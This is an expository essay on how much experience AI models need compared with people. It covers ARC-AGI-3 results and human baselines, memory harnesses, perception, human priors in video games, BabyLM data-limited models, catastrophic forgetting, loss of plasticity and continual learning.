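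The human baseline has changed. Ten members of the public tried each game at a test centre in San Francisco. In March 2026, The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported that the baseline was the second-best of the ten. The April version of ARC Prize's paper instead ranks everyone who completed a level and uses the middle person, or the slower of the middle two if the number is even. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* described the baseline as the median among players who completed the level.

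The last two descriptions are nearly equivalent, but the first is much stricter. If four people complete a level in 8, 10, 14 and 20 moves, the baseline is 10 under the March rule, 14 under the April rule and 12 under an ordinary median. A model that needs 20 moves would score 25%, 49% or 36%, respectively.

All three baselines leave out people who never completed the level. ARC Prize often states that humans can solve 100% of the games, but this means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game completed it. For many games, six or more did. ARC Prize sent a game back to its developer if fewer than two people could finish it. An ordinary person playing all the games would fail some of them and score well below 100%.

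How far below is uncertain. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48%. It cites ARC Prize's records of people playing but doesn't show the calculation, and the number appears next to results on the easier public games. OpenAI also benefits from a low figure because it makes its models look closer to human level. Still, an average of around 50% is believable, because people who give up get nothing for the remaining levels and roughly half of those who finish a level are slower than the baseline.

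### From below 1% to 99.9%

When ARC Prize launched the games, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest of the leading models, at 0.50%. A far simpler system had scored 12.58% in a trial competition the previous summer, although on only three secret games. It was a small neural network that learned to predict which actions would change the screen, and then tried those.

To find out why the models did so badly, ARC Prize studied 160 recorded games by two slightly later models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, which scored 0.43% and 0.18%. *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes three common mistakes. In the most frequent one, a model identified what a key did but not what it was for. In one game, Opus found that one key turned a container and another poured paint, but it never combined the two to copy the target picture.

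The models also mistook new games for old ones, such as Tetris, Frogger or Pong. GPT-5.5 mistook ls20 for Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball at a wall of bricks, and wasted moves testing ideas from Breakout. This is harmful transfer, like the carpenter's excessive caution when she starts to program.

The models sometimes won a level without learning how the game worked. Opus completed the first level of a game called ka59 in 37 moves while wrongly assuming that a click teleported its character. The level was forgiving enough that the mistake didn't matter, but the second level required the player to push shapes into matching places, and Opus kept clicking on the targets.

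Scores rose in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2%. ARC Prize credited Opus 5's result to better reasoning. But The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out that Anthropic developed the model after the format of the games had become public, so training on similar puzzles could have helped. Opus 5 improved much less on a private set of puzzle games called Witness, and when one of those games combined rules in an unusual way, it did worse than the older Opus 4.8. These results offer some support for the suspicion that such training helped, but they don't establish what Anthropic trained the model on.

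In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the secret games with ARC Prize's standard harness, and 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own way of handling memory. In a run with the second harness that scored 98.6%, Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The baseline leaves out everyone who failed, so Astra beat the typical successful player.

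ARC Prize found that a leading model tends to either fail to work out a game's rules or, once it has them, play about as efficiently as people do. ARC Prize had expected that even when a model could finish a game, it would need many more moves than a person to explore it.

### What a model can remember

The gap between 62.7% and 99.9% is due to memory. In July, OpenAI had looked into GPT-5.6 Sol's poor score and found that the official harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every move. The model kept only a list of its past moves with brief notes. Once the record grew beyond 175,000 characters, the harness deleted the oldest part.

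GPT-5.6 Sol originally lost its reasoning after each move in a game and had only a list of what it had done. OpenAI changed two settings so that the model kept its reasoning and the software summarised old material instead of deleting it. The model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text because it no longer had to work out the game afresh at every turn.

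The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared GPT-5.6 Sol's 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2%. That comparison is unfair to Opus 5, whose score comes from the harder secret games. GPT-5.6 Sol's own scores can be compared fairly, since only the settings changed. Chollet accepted the point in his reply, saying that general settings available to every customer were fair, but that harnesses built for the test or containing knowledge of it were not allowed.

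ARC Prize now reports results from two harnesses. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. The table gives Astra's scores on the secret games at each of OpenAI's reasoning settings.

| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
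| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra did better at the lowest setting with its own memory system than at the highest setting without it. The second column barely changes from row to row, so the difference between 98.4% and 99.9% does not mean much.

ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness. Using that harness also lets ARC Prize test every company's models the same way, so 62.7% is the right figure for comparing Astra with Opus 5. OpenAI's announcement instead lists 99.9% beside Opus 5's 30.2% and mentions the different harness in a footnote. The Provider Adapter result seems fairer for comparing Astra with people, though, because the human testers could remember what they had been thinking.

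A harness can also contain help from its designers. Researchers at Duke University built one after seeing three of the public games. It raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of another game, but on yet another game the score stayed at 0%. If a harness contains a strategy that happens to suit a game, part of the credit for the score belongs to the people who thought of the strategy.

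### Numbers instead of pictures

People see these games as pictures, while the models in ARC Prize's tests receive each screen as text, made up of thousands of numbers that stand for colours. Banwait, an independent researcher, argues that most failures start with the model misreading this text, because it can't plan if it can't tell where the walls are.

He gave Gemini 3.1 Pro the first level of the game ls20 in several forms. When it received the level as numbers, it used between 200 and 300 moves and never reached the goal. With a picture, it finished in 12 to 24 moves. When it could also write programs to search for a route, it finished in 6, compared with a human baseline of about 10. These differences are large, but he ran the comparison only once, on one level of one game.

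In a second test, on a harder level, the model failed with pictures alone but solved it in only six moves once he added a description of what each object was and how the game worked. He takes this as more evidence that perception is the problem. But working out what the objects do is most of what a player has to learn, so the description served more as instructions than as an aid to perception.

Banwait also built a system that describes each screen in writing, listing the objects, their positions and guesses about what they do. It runs an openly available model on a single graphics card. It scored 16.53 in ARC Prize's competition, where the winner of an earlier stage had scored 1.21. Many other parts of the system were also new, so the higher score can't be credited to the descriptions alone. On the public games, the system scored 63.5% in a run with the descriptions and 59.4% in a run without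 them, a fairly small gain for something that supposedly explains most failures.

ARC Prize argues that perception wasn't what held the models back, since Opus 4.6 did very well on some games with the Duke harness. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the harness let the model write programs to process past screens, which might have helped it perceive them. The recorded games are more convincing, because Opus 4.7 saw that the container turned and the paint poured and still failed to use what it saw. Poor perception probably lowered the early scores, but it can't explain that kind of mistake.

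### Moves are scarce, thinking is free

ARC Prize counts a model's moves but not its thinking. A model can reason without a time limit and work through hundreds of possible sequences before making one move. This favours machines, because a person with a 20-minute limit and an ordinary memory can't plan nearly as much.

The cost gives some idea of how much work is involved. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 a game. ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 for each game they tried, plus $5 if they finished it, so Astra was about twenty times as expensive. ARC Prize also calculated that electricity equal to the energy a tester's brain used would cost less than a tenth of a cent per game. Neither comparison is exact, since OpenAI's prices include more than electricity and the testers' pay was mostly for their time.

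Whether this is unfair depends on what we want to know. The number of moves measures how much experience a learner needs, and Astra needed less than people did. That matters a lot when each trial is expensive or dangerous, as when a company tests a new drug. But the number of moves doesn't show which learner takes less time or energy.

In a separate test, ARC Prize also let Astra write and run its own programs. In a maze game with guards, Astra wrote one program to find routes, then added others to handle fighting and predict the guards' patrols. It used another to check whether the game was behaving as predicted. The human testers had no such tools, not even a notepad, so ARC Prize treats the result as the performance of Astra and its tools together. People would probably do better with tools too, but most couldn't write a maze-solving program during a game.

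### Games people play for fun

All of ARC Prize's games come from one studio and follow one set of rules about what a game may contain. In *AI GAMESTORE*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026) wanted a broader sample. They argue that the best test of human-like general intelligence would cover every game that people could invent and enjoy. As a first step, they took 100 popular games from Apple's App Store and Steam and had a language model write simplified versions, which people played and corrected.

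Each of 106 people played ten of the games for two minutes per game. Seven AI models played all 100. The models were too slow to play in real time, so the game paused after every second while they chose their next actions. They also received a description of the game, recent screenshots and a place to keep notes. The best model scored 8.5% of the median human score. The models needed 12 to 18 times as long as people, even though most of the games were simple.

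That 8.5% is a geometric mean, which very low scores pull down sharply. Suppose a model gets 20% of the human score on two-thirds of the games and 1% on the rest. Its ordinary average is about 14%, but its geometric mean is only about 7%. The real results were roughly similar. The models made some progress on about two-thirds of the games, usually reaching 10% to 30% of the human level, and made almost no progress on the others.

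Slow reactions don't seem to explain the gap, because the models did about as badly on puzzles and turn-based games. They had the most trouble with games that required memory, planning or working out how an unfamiliar world behaves. Many of the people had probably played similar games on their phones, which gave them an advantage that ARC Prize tries to remove.

All seven models, which included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, are older than Astra. ARC Prize's scores from early 2026 were just as discouraging, and they were out of date within six months. Ying's models also had to rely on short notes and recent screenshots, so they may have had the same sort of trouble with forgetting as GPT-5.6 Sol. For a fair comparison with people today, a model like Astra would need to play the same 100 games with its full memory.

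### Does one rule help with the next?

A player who finishes the first level of an ARC game should find the second easier. *AI Learning and Conceptual Transfer in the Game of Hidden Rules* (Mathew, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies when that happens, using a much simpler game and small neural networks instead of language models. Nine coloured shapes lie on a board with a bucket at each corner. The player tries to move shapes into the buckets, and the game accepts or refuses each move according to a secret rule, such as red shapes going in one bucket and blue ones in another.

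The researchers trained networks on simple rules first and then on a rule that combined two of them. One combined rule required the player to take the shapes in reading order and put each in the nearest bucket. Networks that had already learned both simple rules needed about a fifth as many moves to learn the combination as untrained networks did.

The networks that benefited this much had received the board as a list of objects, each with its own colour, shape and position. Other networks received it as a set of maps, one showing where the red things were, another showing the squares, and so on. These networks gained little from learning the two parts of that rule first, though they gained a lot with a different combination. This fits Banwait's view that how a learner receives a scene affects what it can learn from it.

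Practising unrelated rules first could make learning slower than having no practice at all. Some networks that received lists of objects took more than three times as long to learn another combined rule after practising only unrelated ones. GPT-5.5 similarly applied ideas from Breakout to a game about matching shapes.

These networks started with no knowledge and could practise for up to 10,000 rounds, so their results don't show how quickly a model like Astra learns. But they show that combining parts can be easy for a learner that already knows them, as it was for Epstein's pigeons with the box and the banana. The early levels of an ARC game introduce the parts in a sensible order, so a player who has understood them is well prepared for the last level.

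### Small worlds with an ending

ARC Prize calls Astra's result a major milestone but adds that it is "not claiming that it is AGI". When it launched the games, it warned that a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI. Greg Kamradt, its president, told OpenAI that Astra had effectively reached "human parity on the benchmark". His statement is consistent with ARC Prize's caution about AGI because it is only about these games.

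The games are deterministic, meaning the same move in the same situation always has the same result, so one careful experiment is enough to establish what a key does. A beekeeper who feeds a colony in autumn and finds it alive in spring can't be nearly as sure that the feeding saved it. She would need many colonies, or many years, to separate the effect of the food from the effect of a mild winter.

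The games are also closed, in that each has a goal that somebody chose, a small set of possible moves and a solution that at least two people have found within half an hour. A player who goes wrong can restart the level. Outside a game, much of the difficulty is in deciding what to aim for and which of many possible actions to consider, as it was for Dennett's robot and its bomb. Astra had to infer each game's goal, which earlier models mostly failed to do, but every game was certain to have one.

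ARC Prize has not yet announced a harder version. It says it is considering how to test open-ended innovation and AI systems' ability to improve themselves. Both will be harder to score than a maze, because nobody can predict how many moves a person would need to invent something new.

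## How much experience do machines need compared with people?

GPT-6 Astra mastered ARC Prize's games in fewer moves than a typical successful player, but it had almost certainly already trained on more text than a person could read in a thousand lifetimes. Whether machines need more experience than people therefore depends on what we count as experience. We could count only the moves in the new game, add everything the player learned before it, or also include whatever evolution or a designer supplied.

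### Counting words

*Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (Frank, 2023) estimates how much language people take in. A child surrounded by talk hears up to about a million words a month, or 60 million by age five. A child who hears much less might reach only 6 million. A 20-year-old who has read two or three books a week for years might have reached 400 million.

Many companies keep the size of their training data secret. Frank's figure for GPT-3, a model from 2020, is 500 billion tokens. LeCun's more recent figure for a typical large model is about 20 trillion tokens, or roughly 15 trillion words, since a token is about three-quarters of an English word on average.

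| Person | Words heard or read | How many times as many the model has read |
|---|---|---|
| Five-year-old who hears little speech | 6 million | 2,500,000 |
| Five-year-old who hears a lot | 60 million | 250,000 |
| 20-year-old who reads a lot | 400 million | 37,500 |

At a million words a month, a child would need 1.25 million years to hear as much as the model has read.

These ratios make the model look a little less efficient than it is, because its text also covers subjects that five-year-olds know little about, such as law, chemistry and programming. A fairer comparison would use the amount of text a model needs to learn what a five-year-old knows.

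### Counting what a child sees

LeCun thinks that counting words leaves out most of what children learn from. In a podcast interview transcribed in *Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun*, he estimated that the optic nerve carries about 20 megabytes a second. Le (2025) sets out the calculation in notes on LeCun's argument in *Model Distillation*. Each eye has about a million nerve fibres, each carrying about 10 bytes a second. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 57.6 million seconds, and so has received about 1,150 terabytes. LeCun compared this with 20 terabytes of text for a large model and concluded that the child had seen about 50 times as much data.

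He has since used a figure of about 2 megabytes a second, which reduces the child's total to 115 terabytes. Models are also now trained on more text. At three bytes per token, 20 trillion tokens take up 60 terabytes, about half the child's total. The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* puts all the text on the internet at about 100 terabytes, which would be nearly as much as the child's total.

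Even 2 megabytes a second may be too high. Other estimates of what the optic nerves carry range from 1 to 10 megabits a second, or 0.125 to 1.25 megabytes. At those rates, the four-year-old's total would be between 7 and 72 terabytes, so the child may have received anywhere from about a ninth as much data as the model to slightly more.

A more basic objection is that a learner usually gets less from a byte of vision than from a byte of text. The complete works of Shakespeare take up about 5 megabytes, and at LeCun's lower rate the eyes receive that much in two and a half seconds. A baby who stares at the ceiling for an hour receives 7.2 gigabytes of nearly identical data.

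LeCun accepts that video is repetitive but, according to Le, answers that self-supervised learning needs repetition. In this kind of learning, a system predicts one part of the data from another, as a language model predicts the next token. LeCun is right that nobody can learn to predict data with no patterns. Still, once a baby has learned that ceilings stay where they are, looking at one for another hour teaches it very little.

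LeCun's own research also suggests that most of the bytes don't matter. As The Next Web explains, a system that tries to predict every pixel of the next video frame produces a blur, because it can't predict what will come into view when the camera turns. LeCun wants systems to predict a simplified description of the scene that leaves out the unpredictable detail. If that is the right way to learn from video, the number of bytes is a poor measure of how much there was to learn.

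Children who are blind from birth receive none of this visual data, yet they learn to talk and reason, so the amount of visual data can't be the main reason children need so few words. Experience of the physical world may still be very important, because blind children can touch things, move around and listen.

### Evolution as pretraining

A newborn's brain is also the product of a long evolutionary history. Frank suggests that babies may start with some knowledge of objects, people and events, or with brains organised to acquire it quickly. On this view, evolution was a kind of pretraining, so comparing a baby with a network whose weights start out random is misleading.

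A common reply is that the genome is too small to hold what pretraining stores in a model's weights. The human genome has about 3.1 billion letters. Each is one of four, so it takes two bits to record, and the whole genome comes to about 775 megabytes. GPT-3 had 175 billion weights, which take up 350 gigabytes at two bytes each, about 450 times as much. The brain has something like 100 trillion connections. Even if the genome only set their strengths, it would have just one bit for every 16,000 connections.

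Nobody is born with an encyclopedia's worth of knowledge, but even a very short prior can save a learner an enormous amount of experience. Suppose a problem involves 20 yes-or-no facts, of which only three matter. If a learner treats every possible rule as equally likely, it has to see all the million or so combinations to be sure of the answers. If it already knows which three facts matter, it needs just eight examples, one for each combination of those three. There are 1,140 ways to choose three facts from 20, so 11 bits are enough to specify the right three.

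The genome may also be better compared with the program that trains a language model, which is tiny next to the weights it produces, than with the weights themselves. If so, the genome supplies a way of learning and a few useful assumptions, and experience largely determines the brain's connections.

We can't count everything our ancestors experienced over the immense span of evolution as human training data, because very little of it was passed on. Pretraining adjusts a model's weights in response to every token, but natural selection depends on how many descendants an animal leaves, so nearly everything the animal saw and learned is lost when it dies.

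### A video game without the familiar parts

Experimenters can measure how much people's priors help, whatever their source, by making them useless. Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues did this in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018), using a simple game in which a character climbs ladders, avoids spikes and a pink monster, picks up a key and takes it to a door. The players knew which keys to press but not what the goal was. The researchers changed how the game looked while keeping its layout and shortest solution the same. A new group of 120 people played each version.

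| Change to the game | Average minutes to finish | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders needed an unusual sequence of key presses | 3.6 | 6 |
| Plain coloured blocks replaced the objects | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Empty space looked like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Objects looked like something else, with coins and ice cream for the dangers | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| As well as disguised empty space, every platform and ladder looked different | 7.6 | 14.8 |
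| Decoy blocks hid which blocks were objects | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All these visual clues were missing | 20 | 40 |

In the original game, nearly everyone picked up the key before going to the door. When the key and door were shown as plain blocks, only 42 of the 120 players reached the key first. So players normally worked out the goal because they knew what keys are for.

More general assumptions mattered even more. People were slowest when they couldn't tell which parts of the screen were separate objects, or couldn't assume that things that look alike behave alike. These assumptions are also the earliest to develop. Dubey and colleagues point out that babies treat objects as distinct things by about two months and group similar things together by three to five months, but learn what particular objects are and what they can do with them much later.

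The average for the hardest version may be too low, since many players gave up and the researchers had to raise the pay from $1 to $2.25 to keep people going. Even these players knew that things fall and that the left arrow moves the character left.

To check that the new pictures weren't just harder to look at, the researchers tested a reinforcement learning program on altered versions of a smaller game. The program started with no knowledge of objects, and hiding them made no significant difference to it. It took nearly twice as long only when similar things no longer looked similar, probably because the assumption that they do is built into its type of network. The program needed about 4 million key presses to finish the unaltered game, while people needed about 3,000. With the pictures replaced, people needed about 6,500 and the program still needed about 4 million.

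Priors can also mislead people. In another small game, 30 players saw a robot and a princess, assumed she was the goal and went straight to her, so they missed the rewards hidden in the empty space around her. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

People therefore have much of their advantage in such games before they start playing. But the experiment doesn't show where that advantage comes from. People have to learn that keys open doors, while some idea of what an object is may be partly innate. Large language models are also trained on text about keys and doors, so comparing people with a program that started with no such knowledge, as researchers had to in 2018, makes today's machines look worse than they are.

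### Models with a child's share of text

Since 2023, the BabyLM competition has challenged researchers to train language models on about as much text as a child might encounter, either 10 million or 100 million words. The limits are based on an estimate that children hear 2 to 7 million words a year, according to *Increasing The Performance of Cognitively Inspired Data-Efficient Language Models via Implicit Structure* (2023). At that rate, a child would take at least 14 years to hear 100 million words. On Frank's higher estimate, it would take about eight years.

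The models do fairly well at grammar. The usual test, BLiMP, has 67,000 pairs of sentences with one small difference, such as "the keys are on the table" and "the keys is on the table". A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, report that the best model they reviewed scored 81% after training on 10 million words and only 86% after 100 million. Individual people score about 90%.

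The models do much worse on some rules that children master. To turn "the boy who is smiling is happy" into a question, an English speaker moves the second "is" to the front, because it belongs to the main part of the sentence. A learner that moved the first "is" would get "is the boy who smiling is happy?" In the studies that Bazin and colleagues review, small models hardly did better than chance on questions, even after training on 50 million words, about as many as a child has heard by age five.

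Training models on the kind of language children hear doesn't seem to close the gap with people. Models trained on 4.3 million words of conversation with children scored the same on BLiMP as models trained on 4.3 million words of Wikipedia, and other comparisons gave mixed results. Images and feedback from larger models haven't helped much either. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) reports that no entry trained on both images and text had beaten the organisers' own models, and that no entry that learned from a larger model's feedback had beaten the best text-only entries. The image result is some evidence against the idea that children need so few words because they can see what people are talking about, though captioned photographs are a poor substitute for a child's everyday experience.

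The comparison limits experience only loosely. Models can train on their text about ten times over, so a limit of 100 million words allows up to a billion words of training. The rules also let a model learn from a larger one that was trained on far more text, and only the words that pass between them count toward the limit. That seems reasonable, since children also learn from parents who have had an education.

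In the newest results, the models still do poorly on some basic tests. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares ten leading entries in the 10-million-word category as of 8 September 2026. On a test of everyday physical knowledge, the entries scored between 36% and 41%, when guessing would average 37.5%. They scored between 17% and 29% on keeping track of objects that move, such as knowing that a key moved from a drawer to a box is now in the box. Yang and colleagues entered the overall leader themselves and say that an automated research system developed it. It scored 42.25 on the combined measure, just 0.23 points more than the system's previous model.

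These models' most serious weakness as general learners is that they can't reliably learn a new task from their input. The organisers had hoped to test them by describing a task in a prompt, but Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, report that so little training data didn't produce robust in-context learning. They cite evidence that a mechanism needed for this ability appears only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. Even the lower figure is about 1.9 billion words, roughly 30 times what a five-year-old in a talkative family has heard. Choshen and colleagues still listed the problem as open in 2026. But Frank points out that even a child who hears relatively little language can learn the rules of a new board game at school.

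Charpentier and colleagues report that some models trained on 100 million words did about as well on BLiMP, a grammar test, as a Llama model with 70 billion weights. So the trillions of extra words used to train large models aren't mainly needed for basic grammar. With present methods, they seem to be needed for a model to pick up a new task quickly.

### Choosing what to count

Lifetime data is the right measure for someone who wants to build a language model for a small language. BabyLM's organisers have helped to collect child-appropriate text in 45 languages, but for some they have only about a million words, which a child might hear in a month. A method that needs billions of words is of little use if nobody has written that many, although a model that has already learned other languages might need fewer words in the new one.

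A company that wants a machine to work out how its new factory equipment behaves should count only the data the machine needs for that task, not what it read beforehand. By that measure, the best machines can already compete with people, at least in small artificial worlds such as ARC Prize's games. The fifteen trillion words of earlier training equal what 250,000 children in talkative families together hear by the age of five, but a developer can copy the trained model for as many users as it likes, whereas every child has to start again.

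To judge whether a machine learns as efficiently as a person, we have to count priors as well as data, as Chollet argued. Nobody can measure priors and data on one exact scale, but researchers could make the comparison fairer by training a model on no more experience than a ten-year-old has had. They could then give the model and some ten-year-olds the same unfamiliar games and count the moves each takes. If the model did as well as the children, having seen far more data could not explain its speed. The BabyLM results suggest that today's models would do much worse than the children.

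## Can a machine go on learning after its training?

Suppose a new parasite reaches a beekeeper's district. She loses half her hives in the first year, but by the third she can recognise an infection early and is also quicker to notice other problems. A language model trained before the parasite arrived has no information about it. If she pastes a description into the prompt, she may get good advice, but the model's weights stay the same, so whatever it learns from the description is lost when the conversation ends.

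Learning after training matters for general intelligence because a learner often meets problems nobody prepared it for after its training has finished. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC Prize's games show that a model with fixed weights can master something unfamiliar in one session, but a person can finish one of those games in half an hour, whereas many human skills take years to learn. People can acquire those skills only because they keep what they learned the day before.

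Leaving the training program running doesn't usually solve this. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) explain that new data tend to have either too much or too little effect on a trained network. Developers usually discard the network and train another on the old and new data together, which can cost millions of dollars for a large language model.

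### Overwriting old skills

New training can destroy what a network has already learned, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) traces its discovery to 1989.

A network with only two weights can show how it happens. Suppose it predicts how much honey a hive will produce by adding one weight if there is clover nearby and another if there are lime trees. Both weights start at zero. The first hive is near both plants and produces 20 kilos. The training program has no data on how much each plant contributed, so it raises both weights to 10. The next hive has only clover and produces 15 kilos. The program raises the clover weight to 15 and leaves the lime weight at 10, because the prediction didn't use it. The network is now right about the second hive but predicts 25 kilos for the first. Weights of 15 and 5 would have been right for both, but the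 program couldn't have worked them out from the second hive alone.

Alternating between the two hives would eventually lead to 15 and 5. Researchers call this replay. The system stores old examples and mixes them with the new ones. In *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, the AI researcher Andrew Lampinen describes a theory that the brain does something similar, with one part storing a memory quickly so that another can learn it gradually, mixed in with other experiences.

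The trouble with replay is that the store of examples grows with every task. In *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, Sutton and Dohare call replay an acknowledgement that standard methods don't work for continual learning. Other researchers limit how much the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks can change. This protects old skills but leaves fewer weights free for new ones.

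Networks may also forget less than their test scores suggest. Lampinen cites experiments in which networks that had become bad at an old task still held much of the relevant information in their internal layers. Researchers could recover the skill fairly easily by retraining only the final layer.

### When a network stops learning

A network that trains for a long time can also lose the ability to learn new things, which researchers call loss of plasticity. Dohare and colleagues demonstrated this with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. They used 1,000 categories, enough for about half a million pairs, and gave a network a new pair to tell apart in each task, such as cats and houses. For each pair, they trained the network on 1,200 pictures and tested it on 200 others. Later pairs were no harder than earlier ones, so a falling score meant the network was getting worse at learning.

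On early tasks, the networks got up to 88% of the test pictures right. By the 2,000th task, those trained in the ordinary way did little better than a linear network, a much simpler design, and some did worse.

In another experiment, the researchers added five kinds of object at a time until there were 100. They compared the network with one trained from scratch on the same pictures. Earlier training helped at first, but after 40 kinds of object it lowered accuracy, and by the end the network with earlier training was 5% less accurate than the one trained from scratch.

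They also had a simulated ant-like robot learn to walk by reinforcement learning. When they kept changing the floor's friction, it walked worse and worse. Even with constant friction, it improved for about 3 million steps and then its performance collapsed. After 20 million steps, it was failing every time.

Many of the networks' units had stopped responding. In a common design, a unit adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the total if it is positive, or zero if it isn't. If training pushes the weights so low that the total is negative for every picture, the unit always outputs zero. Training makes small changes that reduce errors, but no small change to this unit's incoming weights would affect its output. The unit can therefore keep outputting zero indefinitely, which leaves the network with one fewer unit to learn with.

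Dohare and colleagues' remedy, continual backpropagation, gives such units a fresh start. Ordinary backpropagation calculates how to change each weight to reduce the error. The new method does this too, but adds some steps after each update:

1. It scores every unit by multiplying the size of its output by the total size of its outgoing weights, and keeps a running average.
2. It ignores units that it has reset recently, so that they have time to become useful.
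3. Every so often, it takes the lowest-scoring of the other units and gives it new random incoming weights.
4. It sets that unit's outgoing weights to zero, so that the unit doesn't interfere with what the network has already learned.

The method rarely resets units. In the experiment with 100 kinds of object, it reset about one unit in the network's last layer every 200 updates.

Continual backpropagation did better than any other method on the picture pairs and eliminated the loss of plasticity in the second experiment. For the robot, the researchers combined it with a standard technique that keeps weights small. That technique also worked well alone on the picture pairs, so resetting units isn't the only way to keep a network learning.

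None of this shows that continual backpropagation prevents forgetting. In the experiment with picture pairs, the researchers measured only how well a network learned its current task. In the one with 100 kinds of object, they deliberately kept the old pictures in the training data.

Researchers have continued to look for the cause of plasticity loss. *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2026) cites several explanations, including silent units and changes in the shape of the error landscape that training moves through.

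### Are large models different?

Lampinen thinks that researchers on continual learning concentrated on the wrong problems because they used small networks. A large language model goes through several stages of training on very different material. If each stage erased what the model had learned in the one before, the final model would be useless. He cites evidence that wider networks forget less, probably in part because different tasks change different weights. Pretrained networks also forget less than networks trained from scratch, and this advantage grows with network size.

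Dohare and colleagues found some support for this when they trained networks to recognise handwritten digits whose pixels they kept rearranging. The smaller networks lost the most plasticity, though even the largest lost some. Normalisation is a standard technique for keeping the signals inside a network in a steady range. Lampinen lists one form of it among the remedies for plasticity loss, but Dohare and colleagues found that normalisation made the loss worse. Both recommend keeping weights small.

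But language models still forget. SIMA 2 became worse at maths and science after its game training, and the model that Huan and colleagues trained to imitate maths solutions became much worse at conversation and common sense. Reinforcement learning on the same problems didn't cause this damage, so the training method matters as well as the model's size.

### Sutton's case for learning from experience

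Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning and one of Dohare's co-authors, doesn't think training should be a separate stage. In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Richard Sutton*, the host summarized his view that language models can't learn on the job, and that we'll therefore need a new design however large they become.

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) argue that AI is running out of useful human data, and that a system that learns only from people will inherit their mistakes. A model trained on human ideas from 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and it would have needed observations and experiments to learn that this was wrong. Their example of a better approach is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that started with about 100,000 human-written formal proofs and generated 100 million more by working with proof-checking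 software.

Silver and Sutton want agents to have a continuous stream of experience lasting months or years, and to learn from results instead of experts' predictions. A cooking assistant, for example, would learn from whether people liked the cake rather than from an expert's opinion of the recipe. But they add in a footnote that an agent may adapt by any means, including in-context learning, so their case for learning from experience doesn't depend on changing the weights.

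Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed made stronger claims in *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, a podcast episode from the venture-capital firm Sequoia Capital. They had founded the company Oak Lab to build agents that keep learning, so they had a commercial reason to stress what existing models lack. Their "big world hypothesis" is that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent can hold only a rough approximation of it and has to keep updating that approximation. For example, a delivery driver can't know in advance how busy every street will be at every hour, and some of what he learned last year will now be wrong.

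This is a good argument that an agent has to keep updating something, but not that it has to update its weights. The driver can also use a map that somebody else keeps up to date.

Sutton also said on the podcast that catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation. Dohare and colleagues' paper doesn't show this, because it deals with loss of plasticity instead. *Addressing Loss of Plasticity and Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2024) comes closer, since it addresses both problems together. The idea is plausible, because an algorithm that identifies the units a network relies on could protect them and recycle the rest. Sutton's design for a continually learning agent, outlined in Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025), also gives each weight its own learning speed, so weights that hold dependable knowledge could change slowly while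 others change fast. But Dohare and colleagues thought systematic tests of plasticity on large language models were still too expensive, and a cure that works on small networks may not work on large ones.

### Notes instead of new weights

The alternative is to leave the weights unchanged and store what the agent learns elsewhere. The table compares the main ways of doing this against retraining and against updating the weights during use.

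| Method | What it keeps | For how long | Effect on later learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long input | The full history of the work | Until the input is full or the session ends | The model can look for patterns in everything that has happened |
| Written notes | Whatever the model wrote down | As long as the file exists | Helps if the notes contain a lesson that applies again |
| Retrieval | Stored documents or past cases | As long as the store exists | Helps if the software finds the right one |
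| Periodic retraining | Whatever developers put in the new training data | Until a later version loses it | Can make the model a better learner, but only after a delay |
| Updating weights in use | Changes to the model itself | Until later training overwrites them | Can make the model a better or worse learner straight away |

An agent that relies on notes is like an office that hires a different temp every morning. The temps all have the same training, and each reads a file left by earlier temps. After a year the file may be so good that the latest temp does the job much faster than the first one did. But the latest temp is no better than the first at learning a job from a file.

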